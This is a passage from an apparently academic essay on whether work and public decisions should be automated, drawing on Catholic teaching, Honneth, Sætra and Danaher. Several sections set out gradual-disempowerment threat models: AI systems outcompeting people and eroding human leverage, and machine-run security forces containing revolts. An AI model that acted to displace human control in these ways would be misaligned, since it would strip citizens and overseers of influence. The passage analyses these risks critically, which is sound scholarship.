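Catholic social teaching has linked work to participation for much longer. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching), Leo XIV (2026) sets out what the Church thinks AI may and may not replace. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers.

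Leo XIV objects to leaving judgements about people to machines (paragraphs 102 to 105) and defends work (paragraphs 148 to 156) for different reasons. An official summary, the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*, says that AI has no experiences, values or feelings, and so cannot and should not take on a role of responsibility. It also says that work may lose its "human and relational value" when efficiency becomes the main criterion. A more accurate machine would not answer the objection to machine judgement, because that objection concerns what the machine is. But an employer could often address his concern about work by using machines differently.

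Leo's predecessor, Francis, gave a more concrete reason in his address to the G7 leaders in 2024. He described judges who use software to help decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software categorises the prisoner using past offences and other data, but people keep developing and can surprise us. By this reasoning, using the software wrongs the prisoner because it treats the past as if it settled the future. Using a machine to lift a crate wrongs no one in this way, and Leo welcomes machines that relieve people of arduous tasks. So even Leo, who thinks both work and judgement deserve protection, is stricter about judgement.

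Leo's defence of work seems to conflict with his account of dignity. He says in paragraph 53 that a person's dignity is "neither acquired nor earned", so it is hard to see how anyone could lose it along with a job. His answer depends on a distinction in paragraph 52. People have ontological dignity simply because they exist, and no failure or exclusion can reduce it. They also have a dignity that depends on their place in society, and what Leo calls existential dignity, their own sense of what they and their lives are worth. These two kinds can rise and fall, so a dismissed clerk may lose a good deal of them while keeping ontological dignity, which matters most.

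Leo brings work and decisions together most closely under the principle of subsidiarity. Under this principle, higher authorities should help individuals, families and local associations do what they can, not take it over from them. Decisions should be made as close as possible to the people affected, so that nobody is presented with "decisions that have already been taken". Leo adds that large technology companies have replaced the state as the highest level in digital matters, because they control access, visibility and economic opportunities. He asks for independent checks, transparent algorithms and ways to appeal. In paragraph 72 he lists employment and access to services together among the choices on which schools, associations and local communities should have a voice.

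On this principle, even replacing welders with a robot raises a question about authority, because the welders can ask who decided to buy it and whether anyone consulted them. A company that decides alone and then pays them generously has still excluded them from the decision. But the principle does not settle how much weight their voice should have, or what should happen if the car buyers and the town want the cheaper plant.

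Some of these claims need the encyclical's theology more than others. Leo calls human dignity infinite because God's love is infinite and unconditional, and someone who does not believe in God has no obvious reason to call it infinite. But a person can believe that everyone has equal basic standing without believing in God, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Leo praises, asserts equal dignity without mentioning God. Subsidiarity needs no theology either, and the European Union has written a version of it into its treaties. Many atheists accept the claim that machines lack experiences and feelings, but it is open to dispute, and even if it is true, it takes a further argument to show that only a being with feelings should judge people.

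Leo also says that algorithms and data are among the goods meant for everyone, because God gave the earth to the whole human race. A secular reader could reach a similar conclusion because millions of people wrote the texts from which AI systems learn. *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on work, says that people who work share in the activity of the Creator. For believers, this gives even dull work a value that no income could replace. The other reasons for protecting work, such as supporting a family and working alongside other people, don't require faith, but they depend more on circumstances and would be weaker if people could get income and company elsewhere.

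### Jobs with little judgement and much obedience

Many jobs give workers no room for judgement and no say in decisions. A call-centre worker who reads from a script and needs permission to go to the toilet is not practising self-government, and if jobs shape citizens, this one presumably shapes them badly. Adam Smith, whom Honneth counts as a forerunner, feared that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become unable to judge his country's interests. Horgan (2025), in *What's Wrong with Work?*, notes that critics object to work as dominating, alienating and exploitative, and that any harm from work will be considerable because most people have to work for most of their lives. A democrat might therefore welcome the automation of such a job, provided that the worker still has an income.

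Honneth would rather change the job. According to a review in Jungle World, he regards occupations as more or less arbitrary bundles of tasks that people could rearrange. The call centre, for example, could let its staff settle small refunds themselves and help write the script. Altreiter and Glassner add that he wants to reorganise the most monotonous work so that its bad effects do not all fall on one social group. The Jungle World reviewer complains that Honneth never discusses whether such changes would clash with economic pressures. They often would, because employers usually split up tasks to save money. Honneth admits that worker cooperatives, his ideal, mostly go bankrupt under capitalism or gradually abandon their aims.

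Machines could make the change cheaper by doing the dullest part of a job and leaving a better mixture of tasks. They could also let the employer dismiss half the staff and give the rest a stricter script. Altreiter and Glassner think Honneth relies too much on the state to choose between such outcomes, and point to trade unions and works councils, which already bargain over what jobs consist of. In Austria, workers without Austrian citizenship can vote for a works council. For some of them, it may be the only election they can vote in there, and they lose that vote if they lose the job, even if the job involved little judgement.

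The experiment by Wu and Paluck also helps to answer the objection, because its participants were lower-ranking support workers under direct supervision. A subordinate job can evidently include some participation even if the tasks stay dull. But the experiment gives no reason to keep those tasks. Some jobs are so degrading or dangerous that a weekly meeting would hardly improve them, and the view gives no reason not to automate them. The view also doesn't justify forcing a more demanding job on someone who prefers an easy one and saves her energy for her children or a choir. Honneth's own condition about free time supports her preference.

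### People without jobs

Linking citizenship to work may insult people who have no job. Carers, retired people and many disabled people take part in society without paid work, and governments have used the link against the poor. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting. A critic can accept Shklar's claim that Americans treat earning as a mark of citizenship and still argue that they shouldn't.

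Honneth tries to avoid the insult by defining work broadly. Harcourt quotes him as counting "all performances essential to maintaining those components of social life" that people currently consider valuable, which includes looking after a parent with dementia. Honneth says that a democracy owes both paid and unpaid workers conditions fit for citizenship. But carers who count as workers under this definition may still lack colleagues, free evenings and anyone to cooperate with. Altreiter and Glassner point out that people often do unpaid work alone, and call for research on how this isolation affects political participation. They also favour a full-time working week of about 30 hours, which would leave more people with time for politics.

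The broad definition still leaves out people who can't contribute in any recognised way, such as someone with a severe illness. Honneth's argument concerns what the state owes to workers, so it doesn't require these people to earn their citizenship or the vote. His position on income is harder to defend. *The sovereign worker* criticises him for rejecting a universal basic income, and for judging the social value of work from a narrow range of places and social groups. A basic income would give carers and people between jobs the economic independence that he lists among his conditions, though it would do little to meet his conditions about recognition and cooperation.

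Honneth's alternative is to offer voluntary public-service jobs to people who are involuntarily unemployed. Austria has tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the former mill village of Marienthal. Honneth suggests low pay for such jobs, but Altreiter and Glassner cite research that found participants cared about getting the normal collectively agreed wage, partly because it made them feel like full members of a working society. The finding supports Honneth's belief that recognition matters, and shows how strongly people without ordinary jobs feel the lack of it.

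Leo can answer the objection more directly, because for him people's basic worth doesn't depend on their work. In paragraph 154 he also calls for rethinking how work is tied to citizenship. That fits his account of dignity but weakens the case for protecting jobs as such. A retired bus driver with a pension, free mornings and a seat on the parish council meets all five of Honneth's conditions without a job, so a job isn't necessary for citizenship. But the driver spent 40 years in a depot and a union branch before joining the council, and nobody yet knows what would prepare someone who had never worked to serve on one.

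## The view that people who are not needed as workers lose political power

A fifth view holds that losing a job is different from losing political influence, but that when enough people lose their jobs, they lose influence too. Suppose nobody had ever needed the retired bus driver's work. He could still vote and sit on the parish council. But a government that needed neither his labour nor his taxes might take less notice of him, and he would have nothing to withhold if it cut his pension.

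On this view, workers have political leverage because ministers and employers need their cooperation. When workers are no longer needed, they lose that leverage, even though they may be as confident and well informed as ever. Honneth worries instead about what bad work does to citizens' own abilities. The leverage view is a prediction about power, so even someone who thinks a machine's rulings are as legitimate as a judge's could accept it.

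### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their account, people give up their influence in small steps that each seem sensible, and no AI system has to plot against them. The more familiar fear is that an AI system will suddenly seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing a career, restates the argument as six claims.

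1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests fairly well. They also produce wars and pollution, but people have become richer and live longer.
2. Several things keep these systems in line, including votes, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for important roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which could make the systems serve people even worse.
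5. When one system stops serving people, others may follow, as when powerful companies influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence over all these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The second claim combines two kinds of control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting for a party or buying one brand rather than another. Implicit control arises because an institution cannot work without people, whether or not anyone meant this as a safeguard. A president who wants to shut down a newspaper needs police officers to lock the building, and some may refuse. In the benefits office, an order to stop paying an unpopular group would have to go through 200 clerks, any of whom could object or call a journalist. If a machine carries out the order instead, parliament keeps all its explicit control over the office, but this implicit control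 is lost.

Competition explains why people would let this happen, because the first organisations to hand decisions to AI experience it as a success. 80,000 Hours describes a financial firm whose AI system trades better than its rivals' staff. The firm prospers, so the rivals copy it. Later, a board that overrules its AI may see the company's share price fall, and officials may find that they do not understand a public service well enough to change it.

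Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks but they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. Neither has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. It also points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules.

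The third claim needs the most defence. It does not follow from the first two, since votes and consumer demand might be enough even without the reliance on labour. The fifth claim could also work in reverse, with a healthy democracy keeping the economy in order. So the argument depends on whether explicit control can survive the loss of implicit control.

### When wages fall from 60 to 20 per cent of income

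In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) doubt that people can keep their political power once they are no longer needed as workers, mainly for economic reasons. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power. If AI does the work, only the second reason remains.

A hypothetical country has a national income of 1,000 billion crowns and taxes all income at 30 per cent. At first, wages make up 60 per cent of income, and the rest goes to owners as profits, rent and interest. Automation then cuts wages to 20 per cent of income. The last column also includes the economic growth that automation might bring.

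| Billions of crowns | Wages at 60% | Wages at 20% | Wages at 20%, income tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 | 600 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 | 180 |
| Tax from owners' income | 120 | 240 | 720 |
| Workers' share of tax revenue | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Votes per adult | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, the government collects the same 300 billion crowns and every adult has a vote. But a slump that cut wages by a tenth would cost the treasury 18 billion crowns in the first column and only six billion in the second. In the third column, workers earn exactly what they did at the start, but the state gets four-fifths of its money from other sources, so their disempowerment is relative but not absolute.

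Automation can also weaken the state's financial reasons for spending money on people. A training course that costs the state 1,000 crowns and raises a worker's lifetime wages by 5,000 brings back 1,500 in tax. If machines do most of the work and the course raises wages by only 1,000, it brings back 300. The finance ministry then has a reason to oppose the course, though voters may still want it and a government may still pay for it.

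Strikes lose force even faster than workers' falling share of tax revenue suggests. When machines needed operators, a general strike also stopped profits and the tax on them, but automated plants keep running during a strike.

The government could not solve the problem by taxing workers harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

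$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable labour income shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling falls from about 46 per cent of national income to 18 per cent. The imaginary state spends 30 per cent, so it has to tax something else or spend less.

The example assumes that governments tax owners as heavily as workers, but most tax owners less. At a tax rate of 15 per cent on owners' income, revenue would fall from 240 billion to 180 billion, and a government short of money would have a strong motive to please the companies that still paid tax.

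However, paying tax does not always bring influence. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) says that the people with the most political influence probably do not pay their fair share. A company that pays very little tax can still put pressure on a finance minister by threatening to leave. Influence seems to depend on everything people could withdraw, including tax.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and the vote

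The view assumes that, historically, states widened political rights because they needed ordinary people. Drago and Laine take an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power spread beyond the elite.

Some modern suffrage laws tied the vote to military service almost explicitly. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and disqualified many conscientious objectors for five years. In Sweden, which introduced conscription in 1901 and near-universal male suffrage in 1909, campaigners had demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle".

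Until 1918, Prussia tied voting power to taxes. It divided voters into three classes that each paid a third of the tax and chose a third of the electors, so a few rich men chose as many electors as the mass of workers. In a country where AI companies pay most of the tax, a similar link between taxes and political power could favor those companies over workers.

The link between military need and political rights has many counterexamples. Black Americans fought in both world wars, and most of those from the South came home to states that kept them from voting. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

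Adam Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) compared suffrage rules around the world from the beginnings of representative government. It found that governments tended to give poorer men the vote in response to unrest, but gave it to women more often when parties expected to gain from their votes. The need for soldiers was therefore only one of several reasons for extending the vote, and the fear of revolt may have mattered more.

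The evidence on taxes is weaker. Isabela Mares and Didac Queralt, in *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation* (2015), found that countries where few people could vote were more likely to adopt an income tax, so elites evidently did not have to share power before introducing it. A bargain may still have come later, if taxpayers demanded the vote once the tax applied to them.

*Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, gives stronger support for the view. They studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich mainly when fighting wars with mass armies, and that extending the vote had much less effect. People who had sent their sons to fight could argue that the wealthy should give up something too. If this is right, poorer citizens got more from the state when it needed them as soldiers than from the vote alone.

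### Whether oil money harms democracy

Drago and Laine compare the future they fear with states that get their revenue from oil or minerals rather than from taxing their people. Such a government has little financial reason to educate citizens or let them start businesses. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and extracting it still takes some workers. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from companies. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

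Results vary widely among their own examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that attributes such differences to how seriously rulers fear revolt. Omanis got hospitals, but their ruler's fear of revolt did not give them much control over the government.

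Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for differences such as income. But a country with oil might have been a dictatorship without it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data on 168 countries going back to 1800. It found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic, and sometimes the opposite happened.

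Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data to allow for this change, oil did seem to harm democracy from about 1980. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the size of oil discoveries, which depends largely on geology. It estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, which very few countries have done, leaves a country's democracy score about 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

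On balance, oil money probably helps autocrats who control it stay in power, but it seems less dangerous to established democracies. Drago and Laine largely accept this. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

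Norway, however, is a poor test of full automation, because its people kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so the state never stopped needing them. The Gulf states pose a different problem for the view. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have almost no political rights. The economy needs workers, but an employer can send one home and recruit another. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they are hard to replace, and many lacked that leverage long before AI.

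Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tests the citizens' side of the tax argument with an experiment in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A campaign sent property-tax collectors door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, and residents there became about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. People who have to pay taxes seem to expect more in return, so a state that got its revenue from AI might face fewer demands and have less reason to meet them.

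### How workers vote when machines threaten their jobs

So far, workers whose jobs are at risk have remained politically active. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used the jobs that similar people had held before robots spread to estimate each person's exposure to robots, because automation might already have affected which job a person had. More exposed people were more likely to vote for radical-right parties.

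Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that areas of the United States with more robots had swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. The margin was below one percentage point in all three states, so almost any factor could have changed the result, and the calculation is weak evidence of how large the effect was.

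Many of these voters had not lost their jobs. Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020), which followed workers in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, found that a sense of falling behind other groups drew people to right-wing populists more than poverty did. Exposure to automation has also been linked with political apathy among workers, in Valentina González-Rostani's *Engaged Robots, Disengaged Workers* (2024), which fits the evidence that unemployed people vote less.

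These studies show that workers threatened by automation act politically and can change who governs, but not that governments then do what those workers want, which is what people who hold this view doubt. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure such influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. Once they allowed for the wishes of rich people and organised interests, the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference to policy. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, which makes their influence hard to separate.

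If Gilens and Page are right, votes alone are a weak protection. But most of the Americans in their data were workers whom the economy needed, so their leverage as workers cannot have given them much influence over policy either.

### Votes, shares, taxes and loyal machines

People may not need leverage as long as they keep the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a new kind of corporation for AI agents, takes this view. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that revenue from taxing AI could go to those who lose their jobs. Taxing AI might even do less economic damage than taxing people, who may work less if their taxes rise.

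Kulveit has replied that people can keep power formally and lose it in practice. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of the king, who once had a large say in how to spend it and now has almost none. Critics point out that English kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully, since Parliament executed one and drove out another. But this history also supports the view, because Parliament's leverage came from the king's need for money. Charles I had ruled without Parliament for 11 years, and he recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots and could not get them without it.

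Another proposal is that people could live as owners. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic argued that companies run by AI would still belong to shareholders, who could spend the profits as they liked. The critic thought power would go to a small group of people rather than to no one. A co-author of the paper replied that shareholders often know little about what their companies do, and that even chief executives may not understand most of it. The critic still disagreed, arguing that companies today mostly do serve their shareholders.

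This dispute may not matter much to the bus driver, because he loses his say whether a few hundred owners or machines hold all the power. Shares would protect him only if nearly everyone owned some and the state kept enforcing their property rights. If he lived on dividends and lost his shares, he could not fall back on a wage, as a worker who loses her savings can.

Taxing AI would address government revenue more directly. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. The tax would be a percentage of what the customer pays. Governments would collect it where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Irwin and colleagues want the tax in place before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens.

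The timing matters because a token tax replaces the state's lost revenue without restoring people's leverage over it. The state then depends on AI companies for most of its income, which moves it from the first column of the table to the second. Drago and Laine add that a country that used such taxes to pay its people a basic income might fall behind rivals that spent the money on more AI.

The last proposal is to give people AI systems that are loyal to them. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want. He says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a better decision-maker could increase their effective control over events. He also suggests that society could deal with problems as they appear. Others imagine everyone having an AI representative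 that would warn them when they were losing influence and help them organise.

Kulveit and his co-authors reply that companies and states, rather than individuals, will deploy most AI systems. A ministry's AI may faithfully serve the ministry, whose interests can differ from the minister's and the public's. Davidson asks why the minister would not notice this and change the AI's goals. A minister presumably would if they understood the system and could slow it down without falling behind rivals, but competition makes both conditions less likely. A loyal AI adviser also helps only people who listen to it and can still judge its advice, and some chatbot users already leave that judgement to the chatbot.

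*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises this view but also partly supports it. Davidson praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive because societies needed a workforce. Once machines do the work, harmful customs and ideas could spread without that check. He still rates gradual disempowerment as a much smaller danger than AI systems, or people using them, deliberately seizing power.

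### Resistance before the leverage is gone

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that hardly resists. He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse, and that they leave out the strikes, protests and new parties that disruptive technology has usually provoked. He mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He suggests that people displaced by AI may be better at organising than these workers were, since many are highly skilled. He also expects the effects to differ between countries, and thinks the European Union's welfare systems and labour laws could perhaps absorb some of the shock.

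Jedlička concedes that the early revolts often had little lasting direct effect, but the Swing Riots may have achieved more. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to trace the spread of threshing machines, and found that parishes with the machines were much more likely to riot. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency, and found that constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Great Reform Act followed a year later.

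Workers whom machines had made less necessary helped to widen the franchise, which is hard to reconcile with the view. They did so by rioting, which frightened people who already had the vote. The 1832 Reform Act mostly enfranchised middle-class men, and many farm labourers had to wait until 1884. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and sent about 500 to Australia.

Governments may have less reason to fear revolt in future. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces enough to contain one, and Drago and Laine point to surveillance and cheap drones. A government whose police are machines also doesn't have to worry that they will side with protesters.

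Jedlička's best answer is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, when AI could not yet replace them, and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI. The studios gave way because they still needed scripts. Workers elsewhere could also use their leverage while they have it to secure shares, taxes or constitutional rights. They would later have to defend those gains without that leverage.

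## The view that only the results matter

The argument about leverage is an objection to automation based on what would later happen to people. Some writers think only objections of this kind should count. In their view, neither replacing a worker nor replacing an official is wrong in itself, and both are acceptable if people's lives go better as a result. Their argument has four steps.

1. Jobs and public offices exist for what they do for people. A bakery supplies bread, and a benefits office gets money to those entitled to it.
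2. The only good reason to keep a person in either role is therefore that lives go better with a person there, including the life of whoever holds the job.
3. In some roles, lives would go better with a machine, once we count everyone affected.
4. In those roles a society should use the machine, whether it takes over labour or decisions.

Critics mostly attack the second step, since someone may want a vote even if the election would turn out the same without it.

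The earlier comparison of the benefits office assumed that people and machines both get 95 claims in 100 right. A supporter of this view would first check that assumption. If the machine gets 98 right, then of 1,000 claims a day it decides 20 wrongly instead of 50, which spares about 7,500 claimants a year a wrong decision. If the clerks keep their posts, the harm to weigh against this is duller work for 200 people. If the office dismisses some of them, their lost income and standing count too. But if the machine is no more accurate, faster or cheaper than the clerks, a supporter would see little reason to prefer either, whereas defenders of human authority would still see a large difference.

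Supporters of this view have to decide what counts as a result. A claimant may find a machine's refusal humiliating, and voters may get out of the habit of watching officials, which are also effects on people's lives. A supporter who counts such effects can accept most of the evidence behind the other views, but will find it harder to reach a verdict because they are difficult to measure. Counting only errors, delays and costs gives quick answers, but the supporter then has to explain why the other effects don't matter.

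### Sætra's magical decision box

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) applies this reasoning to government. Technocracy usually means rule by experts in science and technology. In Sætra's version, citizens or their representatives still decide what kind of society they want, while AI works out the policies to achieve it and enacts them. His argument has three premises: a society should judge policies by its own basic values, which politics exists mainly to identify; it should adopt the policies that best serve those values; and in some areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies.

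Sætra did not think the third premise was true of AI in 2020, but he assumes it for the sake of argument. He asks readers to imagine a society that has discovered a magical decision box, which takes goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. If using the box is still wrong, the reason can't be that its policies are bad. He considers five objections.

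One objection is that people need politics to live well, as Aristotle thought. Sætra replies that Aristotle can seem to rank the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that most citizens take little part in policy now. Debates about basic values might be easier to join than debates about tax schedules. He admits that this would not satisfy anyone who thinks people need to take full part in politics.

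People may also refuse to regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra again replies that they could help choose values, and adds that not everyone bases legitimacy on participation. Hobbes, for example, based it on the security a government provides. But the objection Sætra considers is about what people will accept, while Estlund asked what gives a ruler the right to rule. People can accept a ruler who has no such right.

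The third objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and wellbeing. Sætra finds this absurd because it would rule out assisted braking in cars. He adds that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be immoral either, and that some people would prefer such a machine to the politicians they have. The braking example defeats the objection as he words it, but it does not address Weizenbaum's narrower claim about tasks that require one person to respect and understand another.

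Sætra answers the complaint that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning by arguing that politicians already rely on economists whose methods they don't understand, and can judge a tax system by what it achieves. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives him some support. It argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights.

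The last objection is that nobody would be accountable for the machine's decisions. Sætra suggests holding its makers legally responsible, or appointing a human council to direct and supervise it. He concedes that few people could supervise such a system now, and that most people who build algorithms want to make a profit, so he regards education and strong supervision as preconditions. He also wants people ready to step in, because many models trained on normal behaviour went wrong when Covid-19 changed how people behaved.

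Sætra needs to show only that rule by AI could improve on the governments we have. He would welcome it if efficiency rose and the rest of political life stayed the same. Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment will doubt that the rest would stay the same. Sætra is also unsure whether AI can optimise "wicked" problems, in which people disagree about what the problem is and how to solve it. Much of politics consists of such problems, so his third premise may cover less of government than it seems to. His opponents could accept a point made on a University of Oslo page about his work, that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

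### Automating the state as paid work disappears

Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, combines automating labour and automating government in one programme. He argues that a bureaucracy is already an algorithm, and that automating it only removes the officials and the paper. By his figures, the share of Americans in civilian federal jobs fell from 4.3 per cent in the 1960s to 2 per cent. He attributes the general decline in public employment partly to information technology and partly to austerity. He expects paid work to shrink elsewhere too. A basic income would then support people, and democratic planning would replace markets, using methods like those Walmart uses to forecast demand and restock more than 11,000 shops.

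Hughes doesn't think the programs should govern alone. He calls public policy "inescapably political" and says that algorithms, like officials, tend to serve elites. To counter this, he proposes automating democratic oversight as well, with software that monitors governments and companies, software that organises debate and voting, and eventually devices that extend citizens' memory and attention. He mentions a chatbot that had overturned 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York by 2016. A cheap program can contest every ticket, even though few drivers would spend a day contesting one themselves.

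A government can automate its offices whenever it likes, but the tools for monitoring it depend on a free press, free association and citizens willing to use them. Hughes points out that China's government uses similar technology to control its people, and he blames the government rather than the technology. If he is right, a country should secure this oversight before it automates its offices.

Caputo (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. Most of the essay compares how judges and AI developers use rules and examples to guide decisions that nobody foresaw, but towards the end Caputo suggests that AI agents could take over part of the burden of participation. Few residents have time to follow the local hearings that affect them. An agent that knew a resident's concerns could warn her that the council planned to close her bus route, or speak at the hearing on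 her behalf. Caputo doubts that people should let agents replace them entirely, even agents that represent them faithfully, but he expects warnings alone to bring substantial benefits.

Warnings would widen participation because the resident still decides whether to speak and what to say. But if 5,000 AI agents send comments on residents' behalf, the councillors will need a machine to summarise them, and the hearing becomes an exchange between programs. A resident whose agent speaks for her also gets none of the practice that workers got from the meetings in Wu and Paluck's experiment. Caputo writes that if AI came to distribute welfare benefits better than officials do, a society would have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for human participation, and would need laws to protect that choice from competitive pressure.

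### Why Danaher would end jobs but not self-government

People who judge automation only by its results can reach different verdicts on automating jobs and automating government. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) wants to hasten the end of work, but warns that automating the rest of life threatens people's achievements, understanding and autonomy. He defines work as activity done for pay or in the hope of pay, which leaves out housework and care at home.

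In *The Case Against Work*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine summarising his reasons, Danaher claims that labour markets in most developed countries have settled into a pattern that is very bad for many workers and getting worse, though he does not claim that every job is bad. Each employer and worker behaves sensibly, yet most workers end up worse off. Employers search bags, change shifts at short notice and monitor staff, and a worker who leaves one such employer usually has to find another. Companies have also outsourced much of their work, leaving people on short contracts with risks that the firm used to carry. And work occupies people's minds outside working hours, so that students choose hobbies for how they will look to an employer.

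These complaints could equally support stronger labour laws. To justify automation, Danaher also needs to show that life without a job would be better. He argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) that it would be, provided that a basic income or something similar keeps people from destitution. But he acknowledges that machines good enough to abolish bad jobs would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, where many people find meaning. This is why he prefers games, whose value does not depend on producing anything.

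Danaher's different verdicts on work and government are consistent, because domination is a reason to automate work and a reason not to automate government. Replacing a worker with a machine can free that worker from a boss, whereas replacing an official leaves claimants under the same state and, on his account, less able to understand what it does. But the freed worker now depends on whoever pays the basic income, which is an improvement only if the government treats people less arbitrarily than their employers did.

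### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known evidence that a machine could get better results in public decisions comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from facts such as the charge and the defendant's prior record, then tested it on cases that were not used in training.

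Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, jailing the same number of people but choosing them by predicted risk reduced missed court dates by 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.8 per cent fewer people without changing the rate of missed dates.

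These estimates are uncertain because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues inferred it from the outcomes of released defendants with similar files. This works only if the files contain most of what predicts a defendant's behavior, and a judge may have jailed someone because of something in the courtroom that was never recorded.

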